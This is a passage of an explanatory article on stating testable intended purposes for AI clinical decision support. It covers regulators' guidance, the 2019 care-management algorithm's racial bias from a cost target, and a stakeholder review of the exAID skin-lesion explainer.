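# Design goals for AI clinical decision support, and how a change of purpose alters risks and safeguards

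## What a clinical decision support system is for, and why that determines its risks

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information or advice about a particular patient to someone deciding on that patient's care. Unlike a textbook, which gives every reader the same page on kidney disease, a CDS system can look up one patient's kidney function and warn the doctor that the usual dose of a drug is too high for that patient. *Clinical Decision Support*, on the US government's health IT website, similarly defines CDS as information that concerns a specific person and arrives when someone can use it. The definition covers tools for patients and their caregivers as well as for clinicians.

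Much of this software is simple. In a rule-based alert, a programmer writes a condition and the software shows a message whenever a patient's record meets it, so anyone who can read the rule can see why the alert appeared. *The Basics*, from the same website, lists the usual triggers: diagnosis, medication, age, gender and lab results. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of an alert that a patient may be about to have the same test twice.

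An image classifier learns to sort new pictures from many labelled ones, rather than following a rule that someone wrote. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, does this for skin lesions that might be cancer. In October 2026 it went live across 18 NHS trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals) in south-east England, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

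Risk scores use a patient's data to estimate the chance of a future event. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a score for future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, as an example in an August 2026 discussion paper, which the law firm Crowell summarised in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

The newest systems answer in sentences. In November 2026 the technology arm of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, launched a chatbot that clinicians can question about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*). It works inside the electronic health record and includes 22 calculators (Pennic, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*). Nu, a health coach for patients from the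 company Numan, runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Numan sells Nu as a wellness tool but plans to have it explain customers' own blood test results, a plan that came up at a February 2026 workshop held by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*). The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reported that most of them do not use generative AI.

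### The model, the design goal and the intended purpose

People who talk about "the AI" in a clinic may mean any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The model is the part of the system that does the computing. Given a picture of a mole, for example, it might estimate a 30% chance of melanoma. That estimate alone doesn't determine what anyone should do about the mole.

The design goal is the improvement in care that the designers want to produce. One team might use the mole model to miss fewer melanomas, while another might use it to spare people needless biopsies. These goals conflict, because the first team will want doctors to biopsy even moles with low scores, and the second will want them to biopsy only those with high scores.

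The intended purpose of a system ("intended use" in US law) is the maker's statement of who will use it, on whom, and for which decision. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (MHRA, 2023) explains that UK law determines this purpose from the label, instructions and promotional material, as an objective observer would understand them. A carelessly worded advertisement can therefore make the intended purpose broader than the one in the manual.

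Mixing these up leads to mistakes. A hospital that hears that a model is 95% accurate knows how the model did on some collection of pictures, but not whether family doctors who use it will find more melanomas. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts (*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, 2025). The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI takes a similar position. Many companies build their products on another firm's general-purpose "foundation model", and the FDA expects them to evaluate the finished device and not just that model, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

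### The five parts of a purpose

The MHRA divides an intended purpose into function, population, user and environment. IMDRF's longer list treats the degree of autonomy as a separate feature. That seems right, since a maker can remove human review without changing anything else. Adding autonomy to the MHRA's four parts gives five: task, user, patients, setting, and independence from human review.

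The task is the decision that the output feeds into. The risk depends a great deal on whether the output adds to other help or replaces it. IMDRF compares two uses of an app that relieves pain (a treatment rather than decision support, but the same logic applies). Chemotherapy patients use it alongside their prescribed painkillers, while osteoarthritis patients use it because they cannot take other pain relief. IMDRF considers the risk higher for the osteoarthritis patients because they have no alternative if the app fails.

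The user matters mostly because some users can spot a wrong answer and others can't. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper raises this concern about patients, who usually know less medicine than clinicians. But a trained user does not always make a system safer. IMDRF describes software that shows trends from a wearable heart monitor. If only the patient sees the trends, the patient must decide alone when to call the doctor. Showing them to the doctor too reduces that risk, but the display then has to make sense to two very different readers, and the doctor may change the treatment because of it.

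The intended patients matter because a model learns from particular people. The MHRA gives the example of an eye-disease product for "patients with diabetes" whose training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. Nobody knows how well it works for a 25-year-old with type 1. If a maker leaves the population vague, the MHRA assumes the widest one possible, and the maker needs evidence for that whole population.

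The setting includes the place, the equipment and the other software around the system. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version of its product that assesses skin cancer autonomously from a standard smartphone. The company calls these assessments "clinical grade", but a press release is not enough to establish whether the error rate stays the same when the camera, the lighting and the person holding the phone all change. IMDRF has a similar concern about software that takes its data from consumer wearables, because the software's maker may have no control over the wearable.

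IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of independence. At the lowest, a person considers the output and then decides. At the second, the output takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. At the third, the software acts alone on some results and sends the others to a clinician, which is roughly what DERM does if doctors still see every lesion that it does not discharge. At the highest, no person intervenes.

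People can easily overestimate how much human review a system has. In an IMDRF example, software searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early stage on the way to diabetes, and a clinician reviews every patient whose score passes a threshold. The software never brings up anyone below the threshold, so a patient it wrongly passes over may get no human review.

### How one change creates a new harm

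Suppose a hospital has a model that reads the charts of older patients and estimates each one's chance of having a urinary infection. The ward doctors use it to decide whose urine to send to the lab. The model runs on 1,000 patients. It flags 90 of the 100 who have an infection and 90 of the 900 who do not. Half of the flags are wrong, but this hardly matters, because for each wrong flag the lab finds no infection and the hospital loses only the price of a test.

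Then the hospital decides to treat infections sooner. It tells the doctors to start antibiotics when they see a flag, unless they find a reason not to in the chart. The task has changed, but the model, doctors, patients and ward have not, and a doctor still signs every prescription. Now up to 90 people with no infection can end up on an antibiotic. Some of them will get diarrhoea, and one might have a serious allergic reaction, harms that a wrong flag could not cause under the old purpose.

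The change could still be a good idea, because most of the people who really have an infection will get treatment a day or two earlier, which could save a few of them from sepsis. But whether it is a good idea is a new question, and the hospital can't answer it with the tests it ran for the old purpose.

### Terms for harms and errors

A hazard is something that could cause harm. For an infusion pump, it might be an electrical fault. IMDRF points out that for CDS it is usually information that is wrong, late or unsuitable. Harm is the injury or damage to someone's health that may follow. In the example, the wrong flag is the hazard and the allergic reaction is the harm. IMDRF also suggests counting a loss of effectiveness as indirect harm. This would include a biased model making a ward's decisions worse overall, even if nobody can identify which patient suffered.

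The usual definition of risk for medical devices, from the international standard ISO 14971, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Diarrhoea from an antibiotic is fairly common and mostly mild, while a fatal allergic reaction is very rare, and a hospital has to take both seriously.

There is no widely accepted way to estimate how often software will fail, which makes the probability half of the risk hard to assess. IMDRF suggests assuming that the failure happens (setting its probability to 1) and estimating what follows. In the example, that means starting from the 90 wrong flags. If doctors follow half of them, and one in ten of the people who then take the antibiotic has side effects, four or five people are harmed.

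A safeguard is a feature, limit, procedure or check that lowers the chance or severity of harm. For example, a prompt to check for allergies lowers the chance of an allergic reaction, and having a nurse stay for the first dose makes a reaction less dangerous if one occurs. IMDRF advises assigning software to a risk category before taking any safeguards into account.

The words for errors are easiest to learn from the same 1,000 patients:

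| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A flag on someone who does not have the condition | 90 people |
| False negative | No flag on someone who has it | 10 people |
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the condition whom the test flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | The share of people without it whom the test clears | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Prevalence | The share of all the people tested who have it | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
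| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who have it | 90 of 180, or 50% |

With a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, half of the flags are wrong when one patient in ten has an infection. Patients without an infection outnumber those with one by nine to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces as many false positives as true positives. The positive predictive value therefore depends on who the patients are, and it falls as the condition gets rarer.

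Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. For example, a scan might find a slow-growing prostate cancer in an 85-year-old man who would have died of something else long before he noticed it. He might then have surgery for no benefit. This is not a false positive, because he does have cancer, and a table like the one above would count it as a success. Anyone who looks only at accuracy can therefore easily miss overdiagnosis.

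Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on CDS warns that clinicians may rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to the law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Good software can make this worse. Participants at the MHRA workshop raised this concern about TORTUS, a system that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for the clinician to check. They worried that clinicians would find the notes accurate, come to trust them, and stop checking. The concern is plausible, though it was not based on a measurement. On the ward with the antibiotics, if doctors went from following half of the wrong flags to following nearly all of them, the number of people with side effects would roughly double, to about nine, without any change to the model.

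## How to state the purpose so that it can be tested

A purpose is testable if a study could show that the system fails to achieve it. "Helps doctors make better decisions" is not testable, because nobody could say which result would count against it. Similarly, the MHRA considers a purpose probably inappropriate if the maker could not assemble clinical evidence or run a trial to show that the device performs well enough for it. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* gives developers the same advice.

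Stating a testable purpose takes six steps: checking the need, naming the decision, describing the use, listing the exclusions, choosing the target variable, and choosing the outcome that would show success. The order matters because a team can't tell what a model should predict until it knows which decision the prediction is for.

### The need and the decision

Suppose a hospital finds that it treats many urinary infections a day late and wants a model to predict them. Before anyone builds the model, someone should read the charts of the late cases. If most of the delay comes from lab results that sit unread overnight, a model won't help much, but a message to the night doctor's phone might. According to *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), a guideline from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), makers should compare their product with the alternatives, including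 software without machine learning, and establish that machine learning is necessary. Teams looking for a use for a model they already have can easily skip this step. When outside experts reviewed an early skin-lesion system in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, their first question was whether there was a real need for it.

The next step is to state the decision, who makes it and when, and what that person would do without the software. "The nurse decides whether to call a doctor before the next round" states a decision, which "predicts sepsis" does not. The MHRA considers a purpose vague if it leaves out how the output should influence the decision. IMDRF also suggests describing how early or late in a patient's care the output arrives. This matters because an error in a triage score can still be caught at a later step, while an error in an insulin dose sent straight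 to a pump reaches the patient.

Each decision should have its own stated purpose. The MHRA gives the example of a product that reads health records and is sold as a triage tool, with several modules, including one for sepsis and one for cardiac arrest. Each module has a clear purpose, but the maker needs evidence for every module, and good results for sepsis do not support the cardiac arrest module.

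### Users, patients, setting and output

Besides the task, users, patients and setting, IMDRF suggests stating the contraindications (people or situations for which nobody should use the device), the inputs, the outputs and how both fit into clinical work. ITU goes into more detail about people and places, with examples such as users' language skills and eyesight, room noise, shift work and whether people wear gloves. Most of these details won't matter for most products, but a maker who learns only after release that users wear gloves may have to redesign the touchscreen.

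The MHRA rewrites a vague purpose into a testable one for its invented product for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye from diabetes. In the vague version, the product monitors the disease in patients with diabetes and alerts users when to refer them for treatment. In the better version, optometrists trained on the software use it to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. This version also specifies the scanner, its operating system, a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%. A researcher could test those figures by recruiting such patients and comparing the software's results with an expert's diagnosis.

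The better version still has gaps. It leaves out what the optometrist should do after finding stage 1 retinopathy, which is the mildest stage and usually needs no eye treatment. It also isn't clear whether the 97% describes the software alone or optometrists who use it. A fuller version might be:

> Trained optometrists in high-street practices use the software, with the named scanner, to decide which adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes need a letter to their family doctor about controlling their blood sugar. With the software, they identify at least 97% of patients with stage 1 retinopathy and clear at least 88% of those without retinopathy.

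A narrow purpose means fewer customers. The MHRA still prefers it because a maker can broaden the purpose later as evidence comes in.

Even a clear purpose needs evidence that matches it. In another MHRA example, software is meant to help family doctors spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. But the test images came from one specialist centre, where specialist radiographers used a single type of ultrasound machine. More than 80% of the patients were women, and the patients' ages ranged from 43 to 79. Nobody had tested the software with family doctors. The maker has to run a new study and restrict the product to patients aged 45 to 75, and authorisation comes two years late.

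### What the system is not for

The MHRA interprets a vague description of the population as the widest one possible, so makers have to write down their exclusions. The statement of purpose for the retinopathy product should exclude people with type 1 diabetes and decisions about eye treatment.

Makers also need to consider how people are likely to use the product outside its stated purpose. ITU's list of foreseeable problems includes a nurse using a product meant for physicians, users who missed the training, and patients who are older or sicker than the intended ones. Similarly, an optometrist who is seeing a patient with type 1 diabetes and has the scanner running will be tempted to scan, even if the stated purpose excludes such patients.

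A written warning may not stop this. Participants at the MHRA workshop on language-model products, whose views are not MHRA policy, thought disclaimers were not enough and wanted limits in the software itself. The retinopathy software, for example, could have the user enter the type of diabetes and give no result for type 1.

Exclusions can also be too broad. ITU comments that a product for diagnosis in white women needs no evidence about Black men. This is right for testing, but a maker could use the same reasoning to exclude every group on which it has little data, and those patients would get no benefit from the product. The maker in the gall bladder example plans a further study so that it can add patients aged 18 to 45, which seems better.

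### The target variable

A predictive model usually learns to predict a target variable, which is a particular quantity in a dataset. Often the dataset doesn't contain what the clinician needs to know, so the developers pick a substitute. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call what the model should predict the ideal target and what it does predict the actual target.

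People who use a model often don't know its actual target. The playbook describes a health system with a "risk engine". When an auditor asks what it predicts, the team lead says it predicts risk. The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that the engine predicts each patient's healthcare costs over the next year.

### The 2019 study of a care-management algorithm

That scenario comes from a real case. Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to help choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health needs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that patients with a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically became candidates for enrolment. For those from the 55th to the 96th percentile, candidacy depended on input from their doctor.

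*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

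The target variable caused the gap. The programmes were meant for patients with high health needs, but the algorithm predicted healthcare costs. Black patients got less care than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less. Black patients with $5,000 of costs were on average sicker than white patients with the same costs.

The usual checks would not have revealed this problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. More data about each patient would not have solved it either, since the algorithm would still have been predicting cost. Still, sicker people do cost more on average, and the researchers themselves thought cost was a reasonable choice on some level.

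The evidence for the gap is strong. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. One weakness is that a count of chronic illnesses leaves out undiagnosed illness. But this probably hides more illness among people who get less care, so the true gap may have been larger.

The manufacturer and the researchers then looked for a better target. They combined each patient's predicted costs with their predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

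The response to the study has been mixed in the seven years since it appeared. Two US senators wrote to major insurers about it, and Obermeyer and colleagues turned the method into the 2021 playbook so that other organisations could check their own algorithms. But Obermeyer (2024) reported in written testimony to a Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, though he did not say how many. Some developers still claimed that their cost predictors measured "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state openly what they predict, and that the programmes check those predictions on independent data, which a buyer can do without seeing inside the model.

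### Other ways to choose the wrong target

Cost is a poor target because some people get less care than they need, and other targets can mislead when some patients get more care than others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model that predicted pneumonia deaths. Patients with asthma looked safer than average because hospitals had treated them aggressively. If doctors had used the model to allocate beds, they might have given asthma patients low priority and taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The doctors needed to know each patient's risk with all else equal, including treatment.

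Sometimes the records contain the right outcome for only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that use an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. If doctors order the definitive test mostly for people who already look ill, the model learns from an unusual group. A condition that the electrocardiogram barely reveals can then seem predictable within that group, and the model may do worse on everyone else.

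Even a perfect measure of sickness might be the wrong target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes the people at highest risk from those who would benefit most from help. A care-management programme might do little for someone in the last weeks of life but a lot for someone who has just developed diabetes. Benefit is much harder to predict, though, because past records show what happened to each patient with help or without it, but never both. Some people also think those at highest risk should come first even if others would benefit more. Risk can therefore be a sensible target, but the team should choose it deliberately and state that choice.

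To check a model for this kind of bias, a team needs a measure of need that doesn't share the model's flaws. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating systems before release, sets three conditions for that measure. It must not depend on the training label or the data behind it. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the model's input data. For the care-management algorithm, blood pressure readings might qualify if the model doesn't use them, but hospital visit counts would not, since people with poor access to care make fewer visits. If no measure qualifies, *RISED* treats the result as information, not as a pass or a fail.

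### The outcome that would show success

The target variable is what the model predicts, while the outcome is what happens to patients once people use the system. In a care-management programme, a good outcome might be fewer emergency visits among people with heart failure. A model could predict its target very well and still leave the outcome unchanged, for example because the programme has no free places.

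Some outcome measures improve even when patients are no better off. In *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, specialists in evidence-based medicine warn against judging melanoma detection by survival rates. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people with melanoma and 20 of them die of it, so 80% survive. If a new tool finds another 100 melanomas that would never have harmed anyone, the same 20 people die, but the survival rate rises to 90%. The specialists prefer the death rate in the whole population because these extra diagnoses don't change it.

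ITU recommends putting numbers on each goal. In one of its examples, 95% of radiologists must detect a cancer when they use the system, which requires the algorithm to have a sensitivity of 97%. The first target is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which cancers the radiologists must find or in which images. ITU also recommends a "traceability matrix", a table that links the intended use to measurable requirements. If part of the purpose has no number in the table, the team should add a test or delete that part.

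Deaths and blindness can take years to show up, so most makers will measure something earlier and assume that it leads to the outcome they care about. They should write that assumption down.

### Treating the aim as a claim

One way to state the purpose so that it can be tested is to use a method called claims, arguments and evidence. People usually use it to audit a finished product, but *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* adapts it for the design stage. The team treats the system's aim as a claim that could turn out to be false. It then collects evidence and writes out the argument for why that evidence supports the claim. It also records counter-arguments, including those it can't yet answer.

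People tend to leave out the argument. In the gall bladder example, the evidence was that the software worked on images from specialist radiographers, and the claim was that it would work for family doctors. The missing argument was that family doctors take equally good images. Writing that down makes it easy to see that it might be wrong.

The same method works for the retinopathy software. Its aim is to protect patients' sight, which depends on four smaller claims:

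| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why the argument might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises stage 1 retinopathy | Its results match expert diagnoses on a set of test scans | Scans from high-street practices may be blurrier than the test scans |
| Optometrists find more cases with it | A study compares the same optometrists with and without the software | They may look harder than usual because they know they are in a study |
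| The letters lead to better control of blood sugar | Blood tests before and after the letter | The family doctor may already be doing everything possible |
| Better control protects sight | Trials of diabetes treatment | The patients in those trials may have been younger or at a different stage |

A test of the software's accuracy supports only the first claim. The third claim looks the most doubtful. The maker could study it before training any model by having optometrists send letters about the cases they already find. If the letters make no difference, the maker needs a different purpose for the software.

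*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* reports on a single early-stage project, so it can't show that this method produces safer systems. But the method takes little effort and can reveal a missing study while there is still time to run it.

### Ranking the goals before training

Most teams want fewer missed cases, fewer needless procedures, less work for staff, and equal performance across patient groups. These goals conflict, so a team has to decide which matters most.

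In a hypothetical set of 1,000 moles, 50 are melanomas, and a clinic could use either of two models to decide which moles to biopsy. The last column is for a program that calls every mole harmless.

| | Model A | Model B | Calls every mole harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 49 | 45 | 0 |
| Melanomas missed | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Needless biopsies | 380 | 190 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 61.9% | 80.5% | 95% |

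If the team picks the most accurate option, it will pick the useless program, because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy. Almost nobody believes the two are equally bad.

A team can write down how it ranks its goals by setting a limit on the top goal and optimizing the next one within that limit. If missed cases matter most, the rule might be to find at least 95% of melanomas with as few needless biopsies as possible. The team would then choose Model A, because Model B finds only 90%. The team would choose Model B if needless biopsies mattered most and the rule were, for example, to find as many melanomas as possible with at most 250 needless biopsies. Engineers can't determine from the data whether finding four more melanomas is worth 190 more biopsies, because that is a question about harm to patients.

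Workload needs its own metric, such as the number of flags per day or the minutes staff spend on each one. Model A flags 429 moles and Model B flags 235. If the clinic has time for only 300 biopsies, Model A's extra flags will create a queue that delays biopsies for some people with melanoma.

A team that wants equal performance across groups should set a minimum for each group, because the overall average can be high even when one group's result is poor. Suppose a model finds 97% of cases in one group and 77% in another, and the second group has a tenth of all the cases. The overall sensitivity is still 95%. The team also has to decide what "equal" means. Obermeyer and colleagues require that people with the same score have the same needs, while another team might require the same sensitivity in each group, and a model can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

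A team needs to settle the target variable and the training data before it trains a model. The decision threshold, the score above which users act, can wait, because users can move it later to trade missed cases against needless procedures. But suppose a team decides that removing a harmless melanoma counts as a needless procedure. A model trained on images labeled "melanoma" can't tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones at any threshold. Similarly, a team that wants equal performance on dark skin has to collect enough images of dark skin before training. It also helps to choose the metric before seeing the results, because a team might otherwise choose one that makes its model look good.

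The ranking matters again when the team compares the system with current practice. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* sets out four possible results. The system passes if it produces fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than current practice, and it fails if it produces more of both. In the other two cases, it does better on one kind of error and worse on the other, so whether it passes depends on how serious each harm is. A few more false positives might be acceptable if each one leads to the removal of a harmless mole, but not if it leads to brain surgery.

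## How early stakeholder review can change the purpose

A team can state its purpose clearly and still choose a bad one, especially if all its members have the same training. Showing the design to outsiders while it is still easy to change can help the team find this out. The developers of exAID did this. exAID is a prototype from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) that explains a neural network's classifications of skin lesions. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* describes the review and reports fairly openly where the reviewers disagreed.

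exAID is an add-on meant to help doctors trust neural networks that recognise melanoma in pictures. Such networks had matched dermatologists at this task, but few doctors used them. exAID's developers thought this was mainly because nobody could see how a network reached its answer. The add-on checks whether the network has picked up features that dermatologists already look for through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifying lens), such as streaks, irregular dots or a blue-whitish veil. It then explains the network's answer in words and marks the features on the image. The developers hoped that dermatologists would use this as a second opinion and make better diagnoses.

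The review used Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) divides it into three phases: setting up the assessment, identifying ethical, technical and legal issues, and resolving them. Assessors can apply it to systems already in use, but exAID had not yet had a clinical trial. Its developers had not decided who would use it and were considering both dermatologists and patients who check their own skin.

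### The workshops

The 35 experts included doctors, philosophers, social scientists, policy makers, lawyers and machine learning engineers. They met over Zoom for three workshops, and the process had eight phases:

1. Define the boundaries of the system.
2. Identify the main stakeholders.
3. Identify what people need, from several viewpoints.
4. Treat the aim of the system as a claim that might be false.
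5. Review the literature and collect evidence.
6. Describe situations in which people would use the system, and look for similar technologies.
7. Measure the risks of harm from each viewpoint.
8. Consider the ethical and legal aspects.

The group began by asking whether anyone needed the system, and used the first two workshops to clarify what it was for. The group also had to agree on terms, such as the difference between "early" and "timely" diagnosis. An early diagnosis might find a melanoma that would never have caused trouble, while a timely one finds a dangerous melanoma soon enough to treat it.

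The experts then split into groups of three to five that worked separately to avoid biasing one another. At a general meeting, they merged the results into a list of conflicts and trade-offs. They matched these to the seven requirements in the EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, which include transparency and human oversight.

### Four views of exAID

Two dermatologists said they decide every day whether to remove a mole. They often can't rule out cancer by looking, and they fear lawsuits if they miss a cancer, so they remove many harmless moles. Estimates in the paper range from about 6 to 30 removals for each melanoma. The dermatologists wanted a tool that would spare patients some of these operations. They were less sure that exAID's explanations would persuade doctors, because dermatologists have no uniform criteria for reading dermatoscope images. Many learned from weekend courses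 or books, and a doctor who defines "streaks" differently may not find an explanation about streaks convincing.

Two specialists in evidence-based medicine asked whether the system was supposed to detect all melanomas accurately, or only those that would go on to spread. They cited an Australian study estimating that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men in 2012 were overdiagnosis. They wanted tables of test results to separate harmful from harmless disease. Making that distinction can change which model looks better. In the earlier example of 1,000 moles, Model A found four more melanomas than Model B but led to 190 more needless biopsies. If the Australian estimate applied to those four, only about two would have harmed anyone.

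Three experts in population health pointed out that the training images included no dark skin. Melanoma is far more common in white people, but people of colour who get it are more likely to die, because doctors tend to diagnose them later. The experts therefore wanted the system to reduce both overdiagnosis among white patients and underdiagnosis among everyone else.

Three more experts, including a journalist who had gone through skin checks himself, spoke for patients. They assumed that patients want doctors to catch dangerous melanomas early and leave harmless moles alone. They also asked for explanations in everyday language, a copy of the results to take to another doctor, and someone to call for support. They had mixed feelings about self-screening. It could save people the cost of a visit, but people would still need a doctor to act on the result and might blame themselves if they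 missed a melanoma. A larger share of positive results would also be wrong, since fewer of the people checking themselves would have melanoma.

### Where the views conflict

The deepest disagreement was about early detection. The dermatologists argued that melanoma becomes more dangerous the longer it goes untreated. They said a more sensitive tool would find some melanomas that were going to spread, and the other patients would lose only a small piece of skin. The specialists in evidence-based medicine replied that nobody had shown this. One of them had co-authored a systematic review of melanoma screening that found no robust evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

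Both sides accepted that no test could reliably predict which localised melanomas would spread, but they disagreed about what to do without one. Without good trials, developers who promised to save lives by finding more melanomas could not have supported that claim, although the lack of trials does not show that early detection is useless.

The workshops did not settle this, and the paper is inconsistent about it. Its background section cites five-year survival rates to support early detection: 99% for localised melanoma and 27% for melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body. But the paper's specialists had rejected survival rates as evidence because overdiagnosis inflates them.

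The experts also disagreed about who should judge whether a harm is small. The dermatologists considered the harm of removing a mole small because the cut is small and needs no general anaesthetic. The patient representative replied that only the patient can judge this harm. A scar on the face might matter a lot to one person and little to another, and a cancer diagnosis can frighten someone for years even if the cancer was harmless. The representative seems right about individuals, but a developer has to choose one threshold for many people, so it needs to ask many patients how much these harms matter to them.

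Stakeholders disagreed about whether to let people choose screening for themselves. The patient representative wanted people to hear about the consequences and then decide. The specialists in evidence-based medicine doubted that such a choice is ever free or well informed, because it depends so much on how the information is framed. They thought nobody should offer screening until trials support it.

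Finally, some of the experts questioned whether a tool for lighter skin is unfair. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer in Black people than in white people, so one could argue that the tool directs effort to where the need is. The paper leaves the question open because Black patients with melanoma die more often than white patients with the disease. The argument might justify building the tool for lighter skin first, but not using it on darker skin, where its error rate is unknown.

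### What happened to the aim

*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* reports that the initial outcome of the process was that these discussions prompted the DFKI team to redefine the main aim of exAID. The paper does not state the new aim. It also reports that the engineers had not previously addressed overdiagnosis and would have to do so before deploying the system.

The paper's legal discussion comes closest to stating a new aim. It describes a tool to help clinicians decide on "the necessity of next steps for skin lesions", which is closer to the dermatologists' daily decision than explaining a network's output is. But the paper does not present this as the new aim, and it would fail the test for a good statement of purpose because it doesn't specify which patients the tool is for or what result would count as success.

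Later publications don't fill the gap. In *ExAID*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) mention the co-design process in one sentence. They call exAID a "screening tool" for dermatologists, although the specialists in evidence-based medicine had argued against screening. They may only mean a tool for examining moles. They trained their network only to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, and their discussion of limitations covers image quality and inconsistent labels, but not overdiagnosis or skin tone. They also describe a new purpose, an educational mode for trainee dermatologists and researchers, but don't attribute it to the workshops. The newest publication on DFKI's undated project page is from 2022.

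So the review changed what the developers said they wanted, but these publications give no sign that it changed what they built.

It is also still unclear whether the tool is needed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a similar tool with 116 participants. The explanations made clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but no more accurate. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did report better accuracy. If the first result is typical, explanations could do harm by making clinicians more confident in wrong diagnoses.

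### A procedure for reviewing a purpose

Most companies can't assemble 35 experts, but they can copy the useful parts of this review.

Who reviews the design matters more than how many people do. The exAID developers already had help from dermatologists, and the objection they had missed came from doctors in another field. A team that consults only one specialty can easily assume that all doctors agree. Reviewers should include people who would use the system, people who would deal with its results (for exAID, family doctors and the pathologists who examine removed moles), at least one clinician who doubts that anyone needs it, and patients. The patients should not all be people who believe that early diagnosis saved their lives. Someone who has had three harmless moles removed will notice different problems, and so will someone with dark skin whose doctor missed a melanoma.

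Before the first meeting, the developers should write down the current purpose so that everyone can later see whether it changed. For each plausible use, they should also write a usage scenario, which is a short account of particular people using the system in a particular situation. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026), which describes the use of Z-Inspection on a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes, includes a template for scenarios. The template covers the aim, the people affected directly or indirectly, their hopes and worries, the context, possible future uses, how people interact with the system, any clinical studies, the technology, intellectual property, the law and ethics approval.

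For self-screening with exAID, part of a scenario might go like this:

> A 30-year-old man notices a dark mole on his shoulder on a Friday night. He photographs it with a phone app, which reports a 20% chance of melanoma. The first free appointment is in ten days. The doctor thinks the mole is harmless but removes it anyway, because she doesn't want to overrule the app and turn out to be wrong. The lab finds no cancer.

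A one-line version, such as "patients use the app to check their moles", would hide most of the problems. The training images came from dermatoscopes, not phones. The man has nobody to call for ten days. The doctor is supposed to be the safeguard, but her judgment makes no difference.

Reviewers should write down their objections before they hear everyone else's. Beuthan and colleagues recorded a description of each issue, why it was concerning, a possible remedy and the values in conflict. The exAID paper also recorded which viewpoint each argument came from. It would help to add what evidence could settle the matter and who will decide. An entry for the dispute about small harms might look like this:

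| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | Whether to remove more harmless moles in order to find more melanomas |
| Dermatologists | The harm is small, because removal is a minor operation |
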